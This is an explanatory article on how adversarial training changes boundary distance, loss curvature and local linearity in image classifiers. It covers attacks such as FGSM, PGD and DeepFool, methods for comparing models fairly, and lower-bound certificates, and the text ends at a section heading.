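# How adversarial training changes boundary distance, curvature and local linearity in neural networks

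## What adversarial training does and which quantities are compared

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image. The method responds to a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues described in 2014. A change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate image classifier give the wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

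Adversarially trained networks resist these alterations much better than ordinary networks do, though far from completely. Their geometry also differs in ways that can be defined mathematically: the borders between classes lie farther from the images, and the error changes more evenly around each image. The added resistance usually comes with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

### From pixels to a decision boundary

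A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, dog and ship. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

The network passes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable coefficients in that arithmetic are its weights, written θ. At the end stands one score per class, the logit f_i(x), and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

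p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The cross-entropy loss on an image is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training, which produces a standard model, adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

The calculus used to adjust the weights during training can also be used to calculate how the loss depends on the pixels. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, and each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Almost everything below builds on this gradient.

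*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where their logits are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Crossing this boundary changes the prediction only where both logits are higher than all the others. For example, the network might classify images on one side as "deer" and images on the other as "horse". An adversarial example is a point just across the boundary from a correctly classified image.

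### How large a perturbation is, and how to find a bad one

A perturbation δ is the change an attacker makes to an image, and there are two common ways to measure its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The radius ε is the largest size allowed. On CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual radii are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2.

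These limits describe quite different sets of images. The l-infinity limit is a box around the image and the l2 limit is a ball. If every one of the 3,072 values moves by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the corners of the box lie far outside the ball of radius 0.5. The ball also allows a single colour value to change by half its full range, which is outside the box.

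Under the strict definition in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), a network is robust at x, within radius ε, if its predicted class stays the same for every permitted perturbation δ. Nobody can try every δ, so in practice researchers use an attack to search for a harmful one, and count the network as robust on that image if the attack fails.

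The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as if it were a straight slope around the image, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL. Under that assumption each colour value makes its own separate contribution, and under an l-infinity limit each value has its own separate allowance. The best move is therefore to push every value by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

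δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one gradient computation per image to fool one of their networks on 89.4% of the images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

FGSM fails where the slope at the clean image is a poor guide to the slope a little way off, and Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, advise against relying on it for that reason. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks again after each small move. In its l-infinity form it runs as follows:

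1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Wherever a value has now moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The l2 version steps along the gradient itself and, when the perturbation grows too long, shrinks it back to length ε.

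PGD could in principle miss the worst case, because the loss inside the box has many separate peaks and one could be much higher than those it finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out an isolated peak that gradients never lead to.

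### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single objective with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the radius

The inner part is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to make this raised loss small on average over the data (the E). For each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current network, then takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the originals. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a colour scale of 0 to 255. Each PGD step requires its own gradient, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

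Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, guarantees that a training step computed at the perturbed images also lowers the nested objective when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the justification for using such steps is mostly empirical. The loss on perturbed training images falls steadily during training.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at a large radius overfit to that attack and have no robustness to PGD. This can happen through gradient masking, where the input gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples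 that still exist nearby.

Two percentages summarise a trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation an attack finds within the radius. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so any published figure is an upper estimate. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and lists a model from the same work at 44.04%. By comparison, the leaderboard's model with standard training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

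### Four properties of the trained network

Accuracy under attack measures whether a network fails within a given radius of an image. It shows little else about how the network behaves near the image, so researchers also measure four other properties.

Boundary distance is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, or equivalently the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

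Curvature measures how much a surface bends, and it can refer to either the loss surface or the decision boundary. Loss curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the input image changes, so it is zero where the slope is constant. Boundary curvature describes the surface on which the network scores two classes equally, which may be flat or curved.

Local linearity error is the gap between the actual loss at a perturbed image and a straight-line estimate based on the loss and its slope at the clean image. It is closely related to curvature, but it covers the whole distance out to the perturbation radius.

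The last property is how the input gradient looks. Displayed as an image, its 3,072 numbers may look like television static or like a faint sketch of the object in the photograph. Researchers call gradients of the second kind perceptually aligned. In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and the perturbation that fooled it had no recognisable relation to either digit. They also found that adversarial training made the learned weights of a larger network visibly more localised and easier to interpret.

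### The loss over inputs and the loss over weights

All four properties describe what happens when the image varies and the weights stay constant. In a large, separate literature, researchers hold the images constant and vary the weights to determine whether training has ended in a "flat" or a "sharp" minimum. The two literatures are easy to confuse because both use the terms loss landscape, curvature and Hessian (the table of second derivatives). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) stress in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that their Hessian is taken with respect to the inputs.

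Two-class logistic regression shows the difference between curvature with respect to the image and curvature with respect to the weights. For an image x and weights w, the score is w·x and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), with y equal to 1 or −1. If p is the predicted probability, the largest curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)‖w‖² with respect to the image and p(1 − p)‖x‖² with respect to the weights. A training method that shrinks the weights and leaves the model less certain can therefore lower the curvature with respect to the image while raising the curvature with respect to the weights.

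Adversarial training flattens the loss over inputs but seems to sharpen the loss over weights. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* that this sharpening occurs and increases with the training radius. Their proof covers only logistic regression, and its conditions hold only if each perturbation is as long as the image vector itself. Their experiments are stronger evidence, showing the same sharpening in logistic regression on two MNIST digits and in ResNet-18, a common image network. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports sharper minima at larger radii.

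*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites an opposite finding by Stutz and colleagues from 2021, that robust models have lower curvature over weights. The disagreement may come partly from how flatness is measured, because flatness over weights does not depend only on the function the network computes, as *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) points out. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero), one can multiply the weights and offsets of one layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing the logits for any image. Boundary distance, input gradient and curvature over inputs also stay the same, but curvature over the scaled-up layer's weights falls a hundredfold. Separate evidence is therefore needed to draw conclusions about the function near an image from flat minima, or about flat minima from the function near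 an image.

### Too linear, or not linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail on adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, whereas the usual suspicion before 2014 was that they are too nonlinear. In a purely linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation ε·sign(w) shifts every input in the direction that raises the score, so the small changes add up to ε·m·n. This total grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the score changes by about 96m. Random noise of the same size, with a random sign for each input, mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by less than 2m.

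They also argued that modern networks behave almost linearly because they were designed to be easy to train, and so share the weakness of linear models. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM, which assumes a linear loss. They also found that the logits of one network changed almost linearly as the perturbation grew, and that RBF networks, which are strongly nonlinear, at least had very low confidence when they misclassified adversarial examples. This view implies that a robust network should be less linear than a standard one.

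Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 further on adversarial examples and found that the loss around test images became much less curved. If the loss were linear, a single FGSM step would reduce accuracy as much as twenty steps of PGD. At a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, their standard model kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD, so a linear approximation missed much of the model's vulnerability. After adversarial training, the accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%, and this smaller gap is consistent with a less curved loss.

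A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more creases along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and takes this to falsify the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because counting creases does not measure how sharply the surface bends at each one, and a surface with many shallow creases can still be close to flat.

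The two positions are also less opposed than they sound, because a linear function can have a large or small gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument depends on the gradient's size, since small changes to thousands of inputs, each multiplied by the gradient, add up to a large change in the output. Adversarial training can shrink a linear model's gradient, and the model remains linear. A deep network can have a second weakness, which is that its loss gradient may be small at the input but grow within the perturbation radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hold that adversarially trained models are robust because training removes this second weakness. Comparing two networks before and after training cannot settle whether this explanation is right, because many properties change together.

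The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 184 models from RobustBench with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The average drop in clean accuracy was 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with l2 perturbations, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity, 8.5 on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure is 14.0.

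The best recent models appear to lose less clean accuracy. The leaderboard's top entry for CIFAR-10 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is barely a point below that of the standard model listed there, but the network is far larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. Two of Bunzel's models slightly exceed their standard counterparts, and in the original MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Any geometric explanation of the lost accuracy must also account for these exceptions.

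## Setting up a fair comparison between the two models

A researcher can attribute a difference in geometry to adversarial training only if the two networks differ in nothing else. Such pairs are hard to find among published models. Adversarially trained models vary in architecture and training schedule, some use extra data, and they are often released without a counterpart trained the standard way.

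### The same architecture and the same recipe

Paiton and colleagues measured boundary distances in standard and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16. The distances barely differed between the two standard networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, the larger one had boundaries farther from the images, but Paiton and colleagues link this gap more to the settings of adversarial training than to the architecture. A fair comparison should therefore match those settings as well as the architecture.

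The rest of the training recipe includes the data, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, stopping point and weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed the settings of tens of papers and found them highly inconsistent, even for identical architectures. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a slightly different weight decay could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. Switching the optimiser from the usual gradient descent with momentum to Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%.

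Two models with the same architecture can still differ in training recipe and data, which can distort a comparison. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) paired 71 models from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architecture. For CIFAR-10, they trained the standard networks themselves, using one fixed recipe and none of the external data that some of the robust models had. One adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 had a clean accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 87.9% for its standard counterpart. Adversarial training probably did not cause that improvement, because smaller standard networks in the same collection reached 95%. The fixed recipe seems to have suited the large network badly.

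Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially but downloaded pretrained weights for the standard versions. They found that adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained network are unusually good at fooling others. Adversarially trained targets kept 13.2% accuracy on these examples, against 48.1% on examples made on standard networks. So wide a gap would probably remain if the two versions had been trained more alike, but this design cannot show how much of it comes from other differences in training.

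The rule for choosing which version of each network to keep cannot be matched perfectly. Pang and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy under PGD during training, which doesn't work for a standard network whose accuracy under PGD stays near zero. Settings that suit one kind of training may also hamper the other. Identical settings are the better default for isolating the effect of adversarial examples, and repeating the comparison with separately tuned settings can show whether the result depends on the choice of settings.

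### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned their standard network for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) using adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They chose fine-tuning because it separates the effect of adversarial examples from whatever else happens during a full adversarial training run. The two networks share their initial weights and most of their training history, but the fine-tuned network has had 20 more epochs of training. A third network, given the same extra epochs on clean images, would control for this difference.

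Adversarial training is usually done from scratch, so training from scratch is the better choice for describing the models people use. Fine-tuning a pretrained network can give different results. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on FGSM examples at a radius of 8/255 ended up with almost no robustness to PGD, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on FGSM examples never collapsed, and at radii up to 8/255 its best robustness was within one percentage point of that of PGD fine-tuning. A geometric change that appears with both methods is therefore much better evidence about the effect of adversarial training than a change that appears with only one.

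*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) uses "fine-tuning" differently, to mean attaching a new, randomly initialized final layer to a pretrained network and then training all the weights adversarially on a new task. The standard model for this comparison should be a copy of the pretrained network fine-tuned on the new task's clean images, because the original pretrained network has never learned that task.

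### Images, pixels and seeds

Boundary distance is a safety margin only when the network classifies the image correctly, since a misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the boundary. But the two networks make different mistakes, so filtering each one separately produces two different samples. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 3,000 correctly classified images per model from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Clean accuracy was 91.6% for the standard model and 84.4% for the most robust model, so the filter excluded almost twice as many images for the robust model. These probably included many hard images, and excluding them makes that model look better than it should.

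Paiton and colleagues instead used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly, which allows a comparison image by image. With clean accuracies of 95.25% and 90.83%, the images that both networks classify correctly make up between 86.1% and 90.8% of the test set. This selection excludes the images that only the standard network classifies correctly, which are the ones on which adversarial training reduces accuracy.

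Both networks also need the same pixel scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use values from 0 to 255, and Durgule uses values from 0 to 1. Converting from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies every distance by 255, divides every gradient by 255 and divides every second derivative by 65,025. Many programs also subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ between channels, a ball in the new coordinates is an ellipsoid in the original pixels, and even the nearest boundary point can change. The simplest remedy is to treat this normalization as the network's first layer and measure everything in raw pixels.

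Random seeds fix the initial weights and the order of the training images. Paiton and colleagues trained each of their MNIST models with five seeds and found that boundary distances varied less between seeds for one image than between images, so they used a single seed per CIFAR-10 model. This extrapolates from an easier dataset, but the differences between standard and adversarial training are large enough that another seed seems unlikely to reverse them. Error bars over 100 images describe only one pair of networks, so measuring how much another pair would differ requires repeated training, as Durgule did with three seeds.

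### Why the activation function matters

Measuring curvature is a separate problem in ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Their logits have zero second derivatives at almost every image, and the boundary between two classes bends only where the linear pieces meet.

The loss still has some curvature, because softmax and the logarithm are not linear. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived its Hessian exactly:

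H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

The columns of W are the input gradients of the logits, and p is the list of class probabilities. The formula has no term for how the network bends, so the Hessian at a point depends only on how steep the logits are and how confident the network is. It shrinks towards zero as the probability of one class approaches 1. With ten classes, at most nine of its 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

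One solution is to use a smooth activation function in both networks. Common choices are softplus, log(1 + exp(βx))/β; GELU, which multiplies x by the normal distribution's cumulative probability at x; and ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones. Paiton and colleagues used ELU for their curvature measurements and report that it had little effect on accuracy. ELU's second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at the origin, so it is not twice differentiable there, although they describe it as twice differentiable. The measurement still works because an input almost never falls exactly at the origin.

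Smooth activations can change the trained network as well as the measurement. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), a smoothed ReLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 40.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.4%. Pang and colleagues found smaller and mixed effects on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD was 53.6% with ReLU, 54.3% with softplus and 52.1% with ELU. Their ELU network also needed a tenth of the usual weight decay to train well. Both models should therefore be trained with the same activation from the start.

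The amount of smoothing matters too. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranks activations by their largest second derivative, which is about 0.80 for GELU and β/4 for softplus. Raising β therefore sharpens the bends in a softplus network and brings it arbitrarily close to a ReLU network.

The alternative is to keep ReLU and compare gradients at two points a chosen distance h apart, which is the finite-difference method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. This method accounts for the creases between the two points, and it suits the study of attacks, which also move the input a finite distance. The result depends on h. If the slope along a line changes by 1 at a single crease 0.1 away from the image, the measured curvature is 0 for h = 0.05, 5 for h = 0.2 and 1 for h = 1. This measurement is the more relevant one for ReLU networks used in practice,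 provided that h is comparable to the perturbation radius and the same for both networks.

### How the scale of the scores distorts the geometry

Two well-matched models can still differ in the size of their logits, and this alone changes several of the measurements. We can see this in two-class logistic regression, with the score s = w·x as before. Suppose the weights have length ‖w‖ = 1 and an image of class y = 1 has a score of 1.

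The boundary lies where the score is zero, at a distance of s/‖w‖ = 1. The probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. The length of the loss gradient is (1 − p)‖w‖ = 0.27, and the largest curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)‖w‖² = 0.20.

Multiplying the weights by 10 raises both the score and the length of the weights to 10, so the distance is still 10/10 = 1 and every prediction stays the same. But p rises to 0.99995. The gradient norm falls to 0.0000454 × 10 = 0.00045, and the curvature falls to about 0.0000454 × 100 = 0.0045. The loss around the image looks 43 times less curved, although the boundary is flat in both cases and has not moved.

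| Quantity | Scores ÷ 10 | Original | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary curvature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Gradient norm at the image | 0.048 | 0.27 | 0.00045 |
| Loss curvature at the image | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| Loss curvature at the boundary | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Curvature ÷ gradient norm, at the image | 0.052 | 0.73 | 10 |

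Dividing the scores by 10 also lowers the gradient and the curvature at the image, so the distortion can go in either direction. This matters when comparing real pairs of models, because Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained models are consistently less confident than standard ones, even on clean images. The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights has a similar weakness. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that this curvature shrinks as the weights grow to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

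Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that robust models have small gradients, which by themselves imply small Hessians, so a small Hessian does not prove that a model is more linear. They therefore divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm. This ratio stays the same when the whole loss is multiplied by a constant, but changes with the scale of the logits. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.73 to 10 while the raw curvature falls.

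A comparison should therefore report at least one measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Boundary distance is one, provided the attack used to estimate it doesn't depend on that scale either. The FAB attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), returns the same adversarial example however the logits are rescaled. Boundary curvature is another such measure, because its formula divides the second derivatives of a logit difference by the length of that difference's gradient, which cancels the scale.

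### Checking robustness before interpreting geometry

Large scores can also make a fragile network look robust. If the scores in the example grew a thousandfold, the gradient would be about 10⁻⁴³¹, which a computer stores as zero, and PGD would have no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found it in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all the defence's gradient entries were zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that rescaling the logits during the attack cut another defence's accuracy by about 11%. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports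 the same problem in text classifiers, where extremely confident models seemed to gain two to three times as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training provides.

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack partly to catch such cases, and one of its component attacks uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. They tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a geometric comparison should include it.

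The comparison also depends on the attack radius. Durgule tested two adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies were similar at a radius of 0.1 (73.0% and 75.3%) but far apart at 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%). During PGD at 0.1, the two models had similar loss curves, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440, as one would expect from their accuracies at that radius. Durgule concludes that such curves do not reliably indicate robustness, but that conclusion rests on comparing curves at 0.1 with accuracies at 0.2. Geometry inside one radius may reveal little about robustness at a larger one.

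### What a published comparison should state

- The architecture, activation function, training data and settings of both networks, including the rule for choosing the final version.
- Whether adversarial training began from random weights or from a trained network, and how long it lasted.
- The number of training seeds, and whether the error bars cover seeds or images.
- How many images the measurements cover, and whether both networks classify all of them correctly.
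- The pixel range and norm behind each distance and derivative, and the value of h for finite differences.
- At least one measure that ignores score scale, alongside each network's average confidence.
- Clean accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack at the radius that the geometric measurements cover.

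## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

Written as a formula, the boundary distance of an image x with predicted class y is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f_k(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ) for some other class k

A network's robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the plot of robust accuracy against ε the robustness–perturbation curve. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero. It reaches half the clean accuracy when ε equals the median boundary distance of the correctly classified images.

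Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a network of practical size, so researchers use attacks to find upper bounds and proofs to find lower bounds. Linear classifiers have an exact formula for d(x), and most of the estimates build on it.

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

Suppose each class has a linear score, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Let g be the score difference between the predicted class y and another class k, and let w = w_y − w_k. A perturbation δ changes g by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do:

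|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has ‖δ‖_p ≥ g(x)/‖w‖_q. Some perturbation always attains equality, so the distance to class k is exactly

g(x) / ‖w‖_q

and d(x) is the smallest such value over all the other classes. The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual of ‖·‖_p. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along −w. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute weights, and the shortest route moves every colour value by the same amount against the sign of its weight, as FGSM does.

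If a CIFAR-10 image has a score difference of 1 and all 3,072 entries of w are 0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₂ is 0.554 and the l2 distance is 1.80, while ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and the l-infinity distance is 0.033, or about 8.3/255. If w instead had a single nonzero entry of 0.554, both distances would be 1.80, which for l-infinity is more than a colour value's full range. Two networks can thus have equal distances in one norm and very different distances in the other.

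Dividing by ‖w‖_q converts the score difference into a distance. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call the score difference the logit margin and warn that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger boundary distance. For example, rescaling the logits changes the logit margin but not the boundary distance.

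Random noise is a poor way to find the boundary because its effects on a linear score mostly cancel out. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary is typically about √3072, or 55, times as far away in a random direction as it is at its nearest point. If the nearest point is 0.11 away, the distance in a random direction is typically about 6.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

*AttackBench* (2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two groups. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, search for the most damaging perturbation within a given radius. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which is harder because they must change the prediction and minimize the perturbation's size at the same time.

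DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point it replaces each class score with its straight-line approximation, computes the distance to every other class, and moves to the nearest of these approximate boundaries. In its l2 form, as Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it, the step towards the nearest class k is

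δ = (|f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖²) (∇f_k − ∇f_y)

DeepFool repeats this until the prediction changes and returns the sum of the steps, which can overshoot the boundary. Suppose the score difference along the path is g(t) = 1 − t − t², where t is the distance travelled. The slope at the start is −1, so the first step has length 1. This step changes the prediction, so DeepFool stops and returns 1, although the boundary is at t = 0.618. A binary search along the path corrects the length by keeping one point on each side of the boundary, testing the midpoint, and halving the gap each time. A shorter route may still exist in another direction, which this search cannot find.

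FAB, the attack whose result does not depend on the scale of the logits, also projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary, but it biases each step towards the original image. Xu and colleagues checked whether its output met the conditions for a nearest boundary point. In l2, for instance, the line from the image to that point must meet the boundary at a right angle. FAB passed a tolerant version of this test for over 90% of correctly classified images. In l-infinity it passed for about 85% with 100 steps, but with 20 steps hardly any of its points met the strictest condition. Passing shows only that no boundary point in the immediate neighbourhood is closer to the image.

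The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the search into a single sum to minimise. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, write it, for a chosen target class t, as

‖x′ − x‖ + c · max( max over i ≠ t of f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), 0 )

The second term is zero once the target class has the highest logit, and the constant c sets the weight on reaching the target class relative to keeping the perturbation small. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation found across all target classes.

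PGD can also estimate distance if a researcher uses binary search to find the smallest radius at which it succeeds. AutoAttack results at several radii place each image's distance in an interval, although only the upper end is certain.

All these methods give upper bounds on the distance. If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.3, the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but it could be only 0.1 away even if the attack finds nothing closer. Because no attack can report a value below the true distance, the best estimate for each image is the smallest value that any attack finds. Scionis and colleagues call the curve built from these smallest values the attack frontier. They combined minimum-norm attacks to approach it and tested the combinations on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the defences in l2 and on up to 10 in l-infinity,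 so even this standard test overestimates some distances.

### Lower bounds and exact distances

A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. The simplest kind limits how quickly the score difference can fall. If g(x) is 2, and g can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance anywhere within radius r of the image, the boundary must be at least 2/5 = 0.4 away, or at least r away if r is smaller. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, state the general result:

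d(x) ≥ min( min over k of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k , r )

Here L_k is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the score difference within the radius. For a linear classifier, L_k is ‖w‖, and the bound equals the true distance if r is large enough. For a deep network, it is usually hard to prove a small upper bound on L_k, so certified distances can be far below the true ones.

Wu and Yu estimated L_k as the largest gradient norm among many random points near the image. The sample can miss the point where the gradient is largest, which would make the estimate of L_k too small and the resulting distance too large. The boundary is therefore not guaranteed to be at least as far away as they report.

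For very small networks, verification software can find the distance almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. They ran a binary search over the distance, in which each adversarial example lowered the upper bound and each proof raised the lower bound, until the bounds differed by less than 0.001. The verification problem is NP-complete, and Reluplex could handle only networks with a few hundred units. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy.

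They compared this network with an adversarially trained version on ten images, measuring the l-infinity distance from each image to each of the nine other digits. Reluplex finished for both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In these cases, the average distance was 0.039 for the standard network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, a 4.2-fold increase. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the measurement does not depend on whether an attack succeeds.

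The factor of 4.2 may not hold for the other cases. Over all 90, the average distance was 0.061 for the standard network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a ratio of 3.3. But Reluplex ran out of time on 52 of the standard network's cases, so some of the distances for that network may be too large.

In the 35 matched cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave average distances of 0.042 and 0.18. Both are slightly too large, but their ratio, 4.3, is almost the same as the true one. The attack was less accurate for individual images. In many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's estimate, because gradient descent had started off in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Random starting points did little to help. Attack-based averages can therefore be quite reliable for comparing two networks even when the distances for single images are not.

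### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

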